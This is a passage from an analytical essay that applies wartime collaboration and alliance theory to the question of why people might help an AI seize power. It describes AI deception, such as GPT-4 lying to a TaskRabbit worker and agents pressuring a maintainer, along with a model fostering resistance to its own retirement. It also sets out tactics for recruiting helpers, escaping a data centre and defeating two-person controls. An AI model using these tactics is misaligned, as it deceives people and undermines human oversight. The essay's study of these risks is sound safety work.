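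The result also shows that loyalty to one's country does not reliably produce resistance. Towns whose men had fought Germany under Pétain at Verdun later supplied more people to help Germany, again under Pétain, than other towns did. An AI has no war record, but a respected general, scientist or religious leader could vouch for it, and their admirers might then follow it even if they would never have trusted it otherwise.

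### Rivalry at home

In *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* (2018), Kocher, Adria Lawrence and Monteiro note that fervent French nationalists both collaborated with the Germans and resisted them, so nationalism cannot explain who resisted. They argue that the leaders of the French right collaborated because they expected Germany to win the war and regarded the French left as the greater danger. Working with the Germans gave them a chance to crush the left. This combines bandwagoning with omnibalancing against enemies at home.

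Their evidence, a detailed history of one country, is better on the motives of politicians than on those of ordinary people. A study of the Spanish Civil War suggests that rivalry can matter locally too. According to Kalyvas, Laia Balcells found that the first round of killings behind the lines was worse in communities where left and right had been almost equal in prewar elections. Later killings appear to have been revenge for the earlier ones. Spain had clear front lines, so neither side needed informers to find out who controlled what, and old political divisions had more influence than in the guerrilla wars Kalyvas studied.

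The two studies concern different people, so Jankowski's figure of 5% need not contradict the idea that politics drove collaboration. The politicians at Vichy chose collaboration largely to defeat their rivals, while many of the young men who carried out the policy wanted to avoid being sent to Germany. An AI's most prominent supporters and its ordinary recruits may also have different motives. A party leader might welcome the AI's help against the other party, as the French right welcomed Germany's, without believing anything it said about the future.

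### Power without territory

An occupier holds territory and needs local people to run it. In occupied France, the Germans relied on French officials to collect taxes and French police to make arrests. An AI might instead control services, information or income. It could cut off a person's salary, electricity or prescriptions remotely, without troops in the area.

Kalyvas's zones would then be hard to draw on a map. Two people in the same building could be under different degrees of control if one worked for a company the AI ran and the other grew vegetables and paid in cash. The same person might depend on the AI for all of their money but none of their food. People couldn't escape a payment system by moving to the hills, but they might be able to do without it if enough of their neighbours did too. Some of the reasons collaboration follows control would still apply, since the AI could reward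 people, monitor them and convince them that it would win.

The AI might not be able to protect its helpers, however. An informer in a government-held village is fairly safe because soldiers protect him from the rebels. As long as human police forces still worked, an AI without forces of its own could not stop them from arresting its helpers. Those helpers would be like people who assist the rebels in a government-held village. According to Kalyvas, few people dare to do that. Their risk would change if the AI could warn them of an arrest, hide the evidence, or take over the police.

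The other large difference is that an AI might not need informers. An army needs them because it cannot see who is helping the enemy, and in contested villages people are afraid to tell it. An AI that could read messages, follow phones and recognise faces might identify its opponents without asking anyone. Neighbours could then no longer protect people by staying silent, and the AI could punish selectively where an occupying army would have had to guess. The cases of Israel and Barrancabermeja suggest that this has already begun to happen with human intelligence services and defectors. Surveillance can also lead to mistakes, but an AI could check a malicious tip against other records far more easily than an army can.

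An AI that relied on surveillance and recruited few local helpers would also have few people whose own safety depended on its winning. Occupiers get loyalty as well as information from local helpers, because people who have informed or fought for an occupier know they will be in danger if it leaves. American officers in the Philippines around 1900 noticed that Filipinos who had compromised themselves in this way became the most eager to hunt down the remaining rebels. In Guatemala, the army withheld weapons from new militiamen until they and the guerrillas had killed some of each other's members.

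## Whether a winning AI would reward its helpers

Someone who helped an AI take power would depend on it for protection, as an occupier's local helpers do, but the AI might have no further use for that person once it had won. The payoff model represents this uncertainty as *q*, the chance that a winning AI keeps its promise.

### The commitment problem

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the damage of a war. One of his answers was the commitment problem. Two states may fight even though both would prefer a lasting settlement, because one of them will later have the power and a reason to break any settlement they reach. The same problem drives Christia's armed factions away from winning partners.

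Suppose an AI asks an engineer to disable the controls that keep it inside a data centre, and promises to protect him and make him rich after it wins. Until he disables them, he has something the AI needs. Afterwards he can't take his help back, and it has made the AI stronger. The AI may be sincere when it makes the promise, but he has to guess what it will want when it no longer needs him.

Winners sometimes turn on their helpers. The SA, the Nazi party's militia, fought Hitler's street battles before he came to power. By 1934 he governed Germany and needed the support of the army, whose generals saw the SA as a rival. So he had the SA's leader, Ernst Röhm, and dozens of others killed.

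### Why human conquerors have often paid

Conquerors have also rewarded their helpers, often for generations, and usually because they still needed them. The historian Ronald Robinson argued in 1972 that European empires depended on local collaborators, a word he used without blame. Europe never sent enough officials or soldiers to rule its colonies alone. It relied on princes, chiefs, landowners and merchants, who used their connection with the empire against local rivals. The empires had to leave these people enough wealth and standing to keep their own followers. Robinson thought empires ended when their rulers ran out of willing collaborators.

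The British needed a great deal of local help to rule India. Around 1900, about a thousand senior British civil servants governed nearly 300 million people. Many Indian princes had stayed loyal during the rebellion of 1857, and afterwards the British stopped annexing princely states and let the princes keep their thrones. When India became independent, its new government needed the princes to bring their states into the country, so it promised them annual payments and wrote the promise into the constitution. By 1971 the government no longer needed anything from them, and parliament amended the constitution to end the payments.

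Conquerors also need soldiers for the next war. The Tlaxcalans helped Cortés defeat the Aztecs in 1521 and then fought for Spain elsewhere in Mexico and in Central America. They kept more self-government than most conquered peoples. In 1591 some 400 Tlaxcalan families agreed to settle Spain's northern frontier in return for privileges, including the right to carry arms and ride horses.

A ruler who expects to recruit more helpers has another reason to reward the current ones, because a reputation for cheating would put recruits off. These reasons apply even to a ruler who feels no gratitude, but only if people will still be useful in the future.

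### When an AI would have the same reasons

An AI that could copy itself could use the copies as officials, and could run as many as its computers allowed. A copy would be more likely to share its aims than a prince or a landowner would, although the copies' aims might diverge as they learned different things. But copies of a program can't mine copper or repair a power line. An AI that had defeated every government might still need people to run power stations and chip factories. It would have good reason to treat them well until machines could do that work and build more machines, which would happen sooner if the workers taught robots their jobs.

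The AI would stop needing soldiers once it had no enemies left, or had weapons that worked better without people. Other AIs and surviving governments would count as enemies, so the AI could still need soldiers after one government fell.

A reputation for rewarding helpers is useful to an AI only while it has more people to recruit and they can find out what happened to earlier helpers. An AI that controlled communications could kill its helpers and keep sending messages in their names saying all was well. Even if people could find out, the AI would have nobody left to recruit after the last helper it needed, and so no reputational reason to reward him. If he knew he was the last, he would expect to be cheated and refuse to help. The helper before him could then reason that he was effectively the last, and so on back to the first. In practice nobody would know who was last, which gives the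 AI some reason to keep rewarding helpers, but less as its victory becomes more obvious.

An AI might also keep its word to helpers it no longer needed. Even a misaligned AI might have learned to value keeping promises, or to care slightly about people. An AI that controlled the world's resources would need only a small fraction of them to keep a few thousand helpers in comfort, so even a weak motive could be enough.

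The online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that people would endanger the AI as well as use up resources. They might build a competing superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and killing them could be easier than watching them all closely enough to prevent it. The AI could also use drones instead of paying people to work. A few thousand helpers would be much easier to watch than eight billion people, but some would probably be engineers who knew how to build AI, and all would already have betrayed one side. A commenter replied that a takeover might well kill billions of people, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. Even if the commenter is right, we learn little about *q*, because an AI could spare most people without keeping any particular promise.

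### Goldstein's account of a war between AIs and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's approach to a conflict in which each side could hurt the other. The two sides have resources worth 1 to divide. War destroys some of the resources and gives the winner the rest. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20%, fighting is worth 0.4 to each, so each should prefer any settlement that gives it more than 0.4.

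They may still fight if they disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and humans think it has only 40%. The AI will want at least 0.56 and humans at least 0.48, which together exceed the whole pot. Goldstein expects disagreements like this because there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, the results of AI tests don't translate into chances of victory, and both sides may bluff. He also thinks many people would refuse to believe that an AI could be anything but docile.

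Two sides that agree on their odds of winning a war may still fight if those odds are about to change. This is the commitment problem again. As an invented example, suppose there is a pot worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. A war now would destroy a tenth of both pots and give the rest to the winner. The AI has a 20% chance of winning this year but will have a 90% chance next year.

- Fighting now is worth 1.44 to humanity and 0.36 to the AI.
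- If the AI took only a quarter of each pot, humanity would get 1.5 and the AI 0.5, so both would be better off than if they fought.
- Next year, however, the AI could expect 0.81 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 0.25.
- Even if the AI gave up the whole of this year's pot, humanity could count on at most 0.19 of the next, or 1.19 in all.

Humanity therefore does better to attack at once. Goldstein thinks AI could produce such power shifts because more computing power makes systems more capable, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may improve other AIs. He adds that a settlement can itself shift power. People would strengthen an AI by letting it improve itself, and the AI would weaken itself by accepting an off-switch, so each side would find it hard to concede. The engineer in the data centre has the same difficulty, because the help he sells makes the AI strong enough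 to cheat him.

Goldstein also asks whether the two sides could keep a war limited. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies often limit wars by using what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are conspicuous limits that each side expects the other to recognise, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians. Focal points work best when both sides have the same kind of thing to lose, but an AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, and its computers may be inside human cities. Prisoners of war usually have some protection because their own army holds prisoners too, but people who surrendered to an AI would lack this protection.

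Goldstein's remedies follow from these causes. He wants better ways to measure what AIs can do, and limits on how fast they improve, especially when AIs do the improving. To create focal points, he suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, or publishing lists that match each human city with a computer cluster that humans would destroy if AIs attacked the city. He would also give AIs property and contract rights, so that they gain from trade, and a place in democratic institutions. The limits on improvement seem the most useful, because they would slow the power shift itself. Property and contract rights help only as long as courts can enforce them against the AI.

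His argument deliberately leaves out AIs far stronger than humans, which would have no more need to bargain with us than we have to bargain with ants. An AI that has already won may be that strong, so the remedies could prevent a war but would not protect a helper after the AI's victory.

Treating humanity as one actor also hides the deals in which an AI would give up the least. In the first example, humanity as a whole would refuse anything below 0.4. But the people who run a few important data centres might accept a hundredth of the pot between them, and the AI would not need to satisfy anyone else. Goldstein suggests giving AIs different designs and attaching them to different countries, to make it harder for them to combine against humans. Humans are already divided in this way, and an AI could exploit those divisions.

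### Would a superintelligence prey on people at all?

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) suggests that a winning AI might not reward its helpers. The AI in his model cares nothing for people and wants their resources, which he represents as zinc. While governments can still punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If governments can't punish theft but people can flee to a rival AI, it takes less than it could so that they will stay. If people have nowhere to go, the AI has what Olson called an encompassing interest in human output, because whatever reduces that output also reduces what the AI can take later.

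In that last case the AI compares seizing everything at once with taking a bearable share every year. Let *G* be what it gets by seizing everything, *T* the yearly tax, and *l* what it can collect each year from people it has already ruined. Let *δ* be how much it values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. It prefers the tax if

*δ*(*G* − *l*) ≥ *G* − *T*.

If *G* is 100, *T* is 40 and *l* is 10, the AI taxes people when *δ* is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. It might also bind itself to a fixed tax, as some kings have done, to encourage people to produce more. He admits that the same reasoning is compatible with slavery, though a patient owner would have a reason to keep its slaves healthy and educated.

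Thompson then considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People could respond by producing just enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing. If the AI wanted more, it would have to pay in advance. He takes the idea from the economist Peter Leeson, who studied trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. On this view, the worst outcome happens only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient.

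Thompson relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some work to others. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that power and indifference must lead to massacre, but it depends on human work being worth more to the AI than anything else it could do with the same land and energy. A factory owner may gain by leaving the typing to a slower typist, but comparative advantage is no reason to keep the typist once a machine costs less than her wages.

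Patience then makes the AI more likely to replace people. Suppose that replacing them with machines costs the AI 500 and a year's income, and afterwards brings in 60 a year instead of the 40 it got in tax. An AI with a *δ* of 0.9 would keep taxing people. If its *δ* were above about 0.96, it would replace them, because it would value the extra 20 a year in later income more than the cost. Thompson suggests that people might bribe a self-sufficient AI to do them less harm, but he doesn't explain what they could offer to something that needs nothing from them.

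Like Goldstein, he treats people as one actor. But refusing to produce a surplus would be a general strike, and each person could do better by breaking it, helping the AI in return for wages while the others went hungry.

The argument also doesn't promise helpers anything special. If the AI spared everyone who worked, people would have less reason to seek safety by joining it. In the payoff model, with *q* at 0.5, an ordinary person joins once the AI's chance of winning passes 0.5. If *L*, the loss to people the AI doesn't spare, falls from 100 to zero, that person waits until the chance reaches about 0.86. The powerful state, however, becomes more willing to join. With *q* at 0.1, it never joined because it feared the disaster its help might cause. If it no longer expects a disaster, it joins once its help would make the AI's victory certain, even if the reward is doubtful. Thompson's optimism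 could therefore lead fewer people to help out of fear but make a government more willing to cooperate.

### The discussion under Barnett's posts

A less formal version of this dispute took place online. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett disagrees with most effective altruists about whether to slow AI development. He would bring unaligned AIs into the legal system and expects them to work within existing institutions. The essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* similarly argues that AIs with legal rights might negotiate openly instead of hiding what they want.

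One exchange under Barnett's posts was about whether a misaligned AI should confess to humans who promised to reward it. One commenter thought the AI would do better to trust future AIs, because humans coordinate badly and often fail to keep promises. He then imagined living under an alien species that had values foreign to him and was building AI. He would probably side with the AI, because he thought it had a decent chance of giving him something in return, while the aliens would fail him even if some meant well.

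He was not offering to help an AI against humanity. But someone who saw their own government as an alien oppressor could apply his reasoning to that government, which would be a form of omnibalancing.

Barnett asked why AIs that could make believable promises to such a person couldn't also trade peacefully with people in general. AIs might gain wealth and influence lawfully while humans retired in comfort, an outcome he associated with the economist Robin Hanson. Another commenter answered that nobody could tell early on whether an AI wanted peaceful coexistence or a takeover. He compared the AI to a sociopath who never ages, can copy himself, and makes promises he intends to break once he has enough power. The sociopath might keep every small promise while others could still punish him.

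That is a serious objection to relying on an AI's record, but Barnett's question also raises a problem for a would-be helper. An AI honest enough to reward him might have been willing to deal fairly with everyone, so that nobody needed to betray anyone. A helper gains from betrayal only if the AI is ruthless toward most people but reliable toward its friends. Human rulers have often been both, though usually while they still needed those friends.

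### Whether rival AIs would make promises more believable

Other participants in the discussion doubted that a conflict would set all humans against all AIs. One expected rogue AIs to look for human allies, and the humans opposing them to use AIs too. His or her example was an AI that escapes from OpenAI and allies with North Korea. Another participant expected AIs to fight each other, with humans divided among them. In such a war, helping an AI would not always mean helping the side that most threatened humanity, and people might have trouble telling which side that was.

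An AI with rivals would have some of the reasons that human conquerors had to reward their helpers. It would need workers and perhaps fighters, and if it cheated its helpers, a rival could publicise it and offer better terms. This resembles what Thompson calls a market for theft, in which people move to whichever AI takes least from them.

The market works only if people have something the rival AIs want, people can switch sides, and the AIs don't collude. Leaving an AI that controls only a payment system may be easy, but leaving one that controls the border or a hospital's power supply is much harder. The AIs could also make peace by agreeing not to accept each other's human defectors, as governments do when they sign extradition treaties. If human help added little to their strength, neither would give up much by agreeing.

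The protection would also last only as long as the rivalry. An AI about to defeat its last rival would have the same reason to cheat its helpers as one that had never had a rival. A helper would need the balance among AIs to last for the rest of his life, even though some of those AIs may be improving quickly. Rivalry therefore makes promises about next year more believable, but does much less for a promise of safety after the final victory.

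### Payment now and payment after victory

An AI could reward its helpers before it had won, with money, stolen secrets, medical advice or help against a local enemy, instead of promising them anything about the future. A helper would then need to trust only that the reward was genuine. The AI would bear the risk of being cheated, since the helper might keep the reward and do nothing, but it could avoid most of that risk by giving the reward in small instalments as the helper did the work.

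To put this in the payoff model, set *q* to zero, so that nobody believes any promise about the future, and let *M* be a payment in advance. Helping is better than waiting if

*M* > *dL* + (1 − *p* − *d*)*S*.

The payment has to cover the extra danger the helper creates for himself and the punishment he can expect if the AI loses. The table shows how large the payment must be, using the earlier values of 100 for *L* and 60 for *S*.

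| AI's chance of winning without this help (*p*) | Help adds nothing | Help adds 0.05 | Help adds 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 56 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 32 | 38 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 14 | 20 |

As the AI grows stronger, it can buy an ordinary person's help for less, because he is less likely to be punished for giving it. An early, weak AI would have to pay far more, unless it could hide what it was doing.

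An AI may find it easy to hide its involvement from the people it uses. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, testers found that the model could claim to have poor eyesight and so persuade a worker on the errand website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots. The worker did not know he was dealing with an AI, so he was not a helper in the sense used here, and he had no reason to weigh the risk of punishment or betrayal against his fee. An AI could get much of what it needed this way, though probably not from someone whose job was to guard it.

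A person who knowingly takes the money may still die if the AI wins. He can accept that risk only because he thinks his help makes no difference or because he gives little thought to the future. The promise of a place in the world after the AI's victory instead attracts someone who expects the AI to win and wants to survive. No advance payment can guarantee his survival, so he has to trust the AI to keep its promise.

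An AI could use the first kind of payment to make people believe in the second, since each instalment that arrived on time would make it look more reliable. But even an AI that planned to cheat would pay people while it still needed them, so its record would be weak evidence of what it would do after winning.

### When helpers believe a false promise

If people knew that *q* was zero, a promised reward would give them no reason to join. But they act on their own estimate of *q*, which could be badly wrong. Suppose the AI has a 70% chance of winning and an ordinary person thinks there is a 30% chance it would keep its promise. By his calculation, joining is worth about −63 and waiting −70, so he joins. If the AI never intended to keep its promise, joining is really worth −88, because it adds the risk of punishment to the danger he already faced.

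If a helper wrongly expects the AI to reward him, the AI gains as much from his help as it would from an honest bargain. It may gain more, since it can promise people anything if it never has to deliver. A human conqueror who offered the same governorship to fifty people could be found out if they met. An AI could make the offer privately to thousands, and helpers who had to hide what they were doing could hardly compare offers.

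## Why the typical response may not decide the outcome

An AI that could make private offers to thousands of people would not need most of them to accept. Alliance theory predicts the typical response among a few states, which usually matters most in a war between coalitions because allies combine their armies. But a takeover attempt might succeed with help from only a handful of people who can open a network, approve a payment or switch off an alarm, even if nearly everyone else resisted.

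### The arithmetic of rare helpers

Suppose eight states face an AI and each has a 10% chance of siding with it, whatever the others do. The chance that five or more of them join is about 1 in 2,300, so a theorist who predicts that most will refuse is almost certain to be right. But the chance that all eight refuse is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times, or 43%, which leaves a 57% chance that at least one joins. If each of *n* actors joins with probability *j*, the chance of at least one joiner is

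1 − (1 − *j*)ⁿ.

Now suppose the AI faces 10,000 people, each with only a 0.1% chance of joining. On average, ten join, and the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 22,000. The chance that all 10,000 people refuse would match the chance that all eight states refuse only if each person's chance of joining fell to about 1 in 12,000.

The 0.1% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. For comparison, roughly 0.5% of French adults were on the wartime list of collaborators, but they lived under an occupying army.

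A single person can also offer an AI far less than a state can, since a state has an army, territory and power stations. Most of the 10,000 would have nothing the AI needed. If only 50 of them held positions that mattered, the chance of finding a helper among them would be about 5%. Employers usually screen people in such positions, which should lower the chance further. In the payoff model, someone whose help greatly raises the AI's chance of winning also has a strong reason to refuse if he distrusts it. But he has to know how much his help matters, and an AI could hide that by asking for something that looked minor.

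A state can therefore balance while some of its employees bandwagon. In 1985, when the United States was spending heavily to contain the Soviet Union, the CIA officer Aldrich Ames began selling Moscow the names of Soviet citizens who were spying for Washington. The Soviet authorities executed at least ten of them, and the Americans took nine years to catch Ames. Ames spied for money, while the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb in the 1940s, did so out of conviction.

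Neither man changed which side his government was on, and the United States outlasted the Soviet Union despite what both men did. The Soviet Union needed many things besides secrets. A helper could do more damage in a contest with an AI if the AI needed only access to certain computers, which one person might be able to give in an afternoon.

### When people's choices are connected

The formula assumes that each actor decides independently, but states watch one another closely. If all eight always made the same choice, the chance of at least one joiner would fall from 57% to 10%, because either all would join or none would. If instead one state's decision to join always drove the other seven to oppose the AI, there could never be more than one joiner. Each state could still have a 10% chance of being that joiner, so the chance of having one would rise to 80%. Most states could therefore balance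 vigorously against the AI while the chance that one joins it remains high.

People's choices are connected too, because people hear the same news and talk to one another. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an event that affects all 10,000 people, such as a convincing report that the AI has already won. If it happens, each person has a 2% chance of joining, and if it doesn't, nobody joins. Each person's overall chance of joining is still 0.1%, and the average number of joiners is still ten. But the risks are very different, because there is now a 95% chance that nobody joins and a 5% chance that about 200 people do.

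| What the AI needs | Chance if people decide independently | Chance if they respond to a shared event |
|---|---|---|
| One helper anywhere among the 10,000 | Almost 100% | 5% |
| Twenty helpers among the 10,000 | 0.3% | 5% |
| One helper in each of three particular teams of 50 | 0.01% | 1.3% |

An event that affects many people at once makes a lone helper less likely but a group of helpers more likely. This matters because organisations often guard dangerous equipment by requiring several people to act together. American rules, for example, require two people to be present around nuclear weapons. Such a requirement works extremely well with three independent teams, but it is about a hundred times less effective if the same news or argument can sway all three at once. Choosing members from different professions, or letting them use different sources of information, would restore some of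 the protection.

### People who refuse and report

Recruiting is also dangerous for the AI, because someone it approaches may report it. Suppose it approaches people one at a time. Each agrees with probability *a*, reports the offer with probability *r*, and otherwise ignores it. Those who ignore it change nothing, so everything depends on whether the first person to react agrees or reports. The chance that the AI gets a helper before anyone reports it is

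*a*/(*a* + *r*).

If 0.1% of people would agree to help the AI and 5% would report it, the chance that it finds a helper before anyone reports it is only about 2%. Having 10,000 candidates hardly helps, because the AI can expect someone to either agree or report it after about twenty approaches, and that person will nearly always report it. The chance of getting three helpers before the first report is about 1 in 133,000.

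An AI that chose its targets well would do much better. If it could find people who were 20% likely to agree and 5% likely to report it, it would recruit one helper before anyone reported it 80% of the time, and three helpers 51% of the time. Spy agencies look for people with debts, grievances or vanity for the same reason, and an AI that could read people's messages might find them faster. How loyal people are on average would then matter less than how well the AI could identify the exceptions.

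A report also helps only if someone acts on it. For an AI that chooses people at random, the chance of getting a helper before the authorities act would rise from 2% to 17% if they acted on only one report in ten. On the other hand, someone the AI approaches in private has less reason than a witness in the volunteer's dilemma to leave the report to others, because he may be the only person who knows. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its tests had put pressure on the maintainer of a real software project, who refused.

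Rare people can also help the defence. If 50 employees each have an independent 5% chance of noticing that a colleague is helping an AI, the chance that at least one notices is 92%. An AI that needed its helpers to stay undetected for months would have to evade many such people, but one that needed only a single quick act might not.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some people have already tried to stop a company from withdrawing an AI. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and, for most users, removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for fifteen months. Thousands protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days, but retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after about two weeks' notice.

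*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found that people also disputed whether the newer models were adequate replacements and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable.

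Many of these users wanted to keep a product they liked, which is an ordinary interest. But GPT-4o had not promised to protect its defenders or give them a share of anything, so *R* and *q* in the payoff model don't explain why they spoke up for it. The campaigners who called it a friend acted out of attachment, not the fear or hope of gain that alliance theorists study.

A researcher quoted in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) warned that a model designed for emotional attunement can influence its users to actively oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety problem. According to Wu, a member of OpenAI's technical staff had called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped that it would die soon. If the staff member was right, the people campaigning to keep GPT-4o were defending a model with undesirable goals. But they did not believe this, and they protested openly,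 as dissatisfied customers do.

There is no reliable estimate of how many people felt this way. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, whose owners chose to write in public. When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement in January, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That would be half a million people in a service with 500 million users, though choosing a model from a menu takes much less commitment than campaigning for it. OpenAI attributed the earlier reversal to feedback from some of its paying users. A small minority therefore helped keep the model available for another six months but could not prevent its retirement.

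### What surveys can and cannot find

Most people do not want an AI to govern them. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In IE University's *European Tech Insights*, 90% of Europeans preferred an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI.

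Other questions get quite different answers. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) reports a survey of 1,496 likely American voters under 40. In it, 41% favoured taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI control most policy decisions, while 49% were against. Some 35% would have let an AI control the world's largest militaries. But the first question began with a statement that many Americans were unhappy with their officials, and the question about militaries gave the purpose as reducing deaths from war. Rasmussen ran the survey with an advocacy website, StoppingSocialism.com.

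People may also think that an AI would decide well without wanting it to decide. The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries, most of them under 35, and 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, but only 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions for them. Even when told to assume that the AI would decide more accurately than humans, 65.8% thought it should never set the rules everyone lives under. The same group's *Democracy and AI* reports that 28% of participants in its surveys thought an AI should override rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. This comes closest to approving of an AI that disobeys, but participants were asked only about cases where the AI had calculated a better outcome.

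Election results are a small test of these opinions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes several attempts to present an AI as a politician, in countries including New Zealand, Russia and Denmark, and finds that they got more attention from the media than from voters. In Tama City, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, support for an "AI Mayor" fell in later elections, and the candidate received only 516 votes in 2022.

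All these surveys are about governments or employers openly handing over authority, and someone who favours that may still be horrified by an AI that takes it. They also cannot measure rare behaviour. If 0.1% of people would knowingly help an AI seize power, a survey of 1,103 people would include about one of them. More respondents than that will answer carelessly or as a joke, and the one real helper would have good reason to lie. An analyst can therefore learn a good deal about the typical response from a survey, but almost nothing about the number of helpers.

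Where the exceptions work matters more. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, an article in Vox, describes a symposium for people who think AI could become humanity's moral superior and should inherit the world, even if humans die out. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also says that the idea of letting AI succeed humanity is gaining momentum, but gives no figures. Attending the symposium is not evidence of agreement, since the journalist attended too. Even someone who hopes for a worthy successor might strongly oppose a particular AI that lied to get power. Many people in these companies also have the opposite worry, and 1,171 employees signed the July letter about slowing development. Still, if one person with access to a company's most capable models was prepared to help them escape, the opinions of the other staff would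 not stop that person.

### How well AI persuades people

An AI could also try to persuade people to become the helpers it needed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The AI moved people's ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

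The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced nearly 300 in less than a second. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people largely couldn't tell them apart.

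In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21p. Both changed what people did with real money, but the sum was small, the cause was popular, and giving to a children's charity is very different from betraying an employer, let alone everyone else.

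The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months. A brief effect could be enough for an AI that needed one quick favour, but if it needed someone's help for a year, it would have to keep talking to them.

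Average effects can be misleading when the outcome depends on a few people. Suppose people's willingness to help an AI follows a bell curve, and only the most willing 0.1% would help. If persuasion raises everyone's willingness by a fifth of a standard deviation, the share above the old average rises only from 50% to 58%. But the share who would help rises from 0.1% to 0.19%, so the number of helpers nearly doubles. Nobody knows whether willingness to betray other people in this way follows a bell curve, or whether arguments that change opinions about policy would affect it at all.

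### People who help without choosing a side

The campaign for GPT-4o, the surveys, the persuasion experiments and the software maintainer's case do not show anyone knowingly helping an AI take over. An AI may not need knowing help, since it could deceive people, as in the TaskRabbit test, or pay them without explaining what the work was for.

In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals who had used AI to imitate the company's finance chief and other colleagues on a video call. The employee thought the firm had ordered the payment, so greater loyalty to it would not have prevented the transfer.

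Alliance theory does not apply to people who help the AI without knowing it. The theory predicts how actors respond to a threat they recognise, but a deceived employee thinks he is following his boss's instructions, and a paid contractor thinks he is doing an ordinary job. Whether they cooperate depends on how convincing the story is, what the work pays and whether the employer routinely checks instructions. A person who suspects the truth but avoids asking is harder to classify, because he has not knowingly joined the AI but, unlike the Arup employee, could have found out. Threatening him with punishment might make him ask.

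Deceived helpers are probably much easier to find than knowing ones. Firms that test their staff with fake phishing messages often find that several per cent click. Suppose an AI deceives 3% of the people it approaches, while 1% see through it and report it. By the earlier formula, it would get help before anyone reported it 75% of the time, compared with 2% for an open offer to people chosen at random. People report deceptions less often than open offers because most of those who aren't fooled just delete the message.

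Knowing helpers and deceived ones call for different remedies. Severe punishment may deter someone who is weighing a bribe, but it can't deter someone who doesn't know he is helping an AI. An employer can protect against deception by making staff confirm unusual requests through a separate channel, such as a telephone number they already have. That would not stop a knowing helper, who would confirm the request himself. Requiring a second person to approve the action offers some protection against both kinds of helper, provided the AI can't fool or recruit that person too.

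### When nobody chooses a side

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans could lose control without any AI planning to take it. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of national output. Companies therefore need people as workers and customers, while governments need them as taxpayers.

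If AI did most of the work, workers would no longer receive most of the income, and strikes would lose most of their effect. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that kept humans in charge of important decisions would lose business to those that did not. People might stay rich but lose influence, or they might eventually be unable to compete with AI systems for land and energy.

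The change could be slow enough to look harmless. If organisations handed AI a tenth of their remaining human decisions every year, people would be making fewer than half of the decisions after seven years and about 12% after twenty, but no single year would stand out. A manager who let an AI choose suppliers would not be balancing, bandwagoning or even waiting, because he would not know of any contest. Typical behaviour would decide the outcome here, but that behaviour would be how most people buy and use software, which alliance theory does not try to predict.

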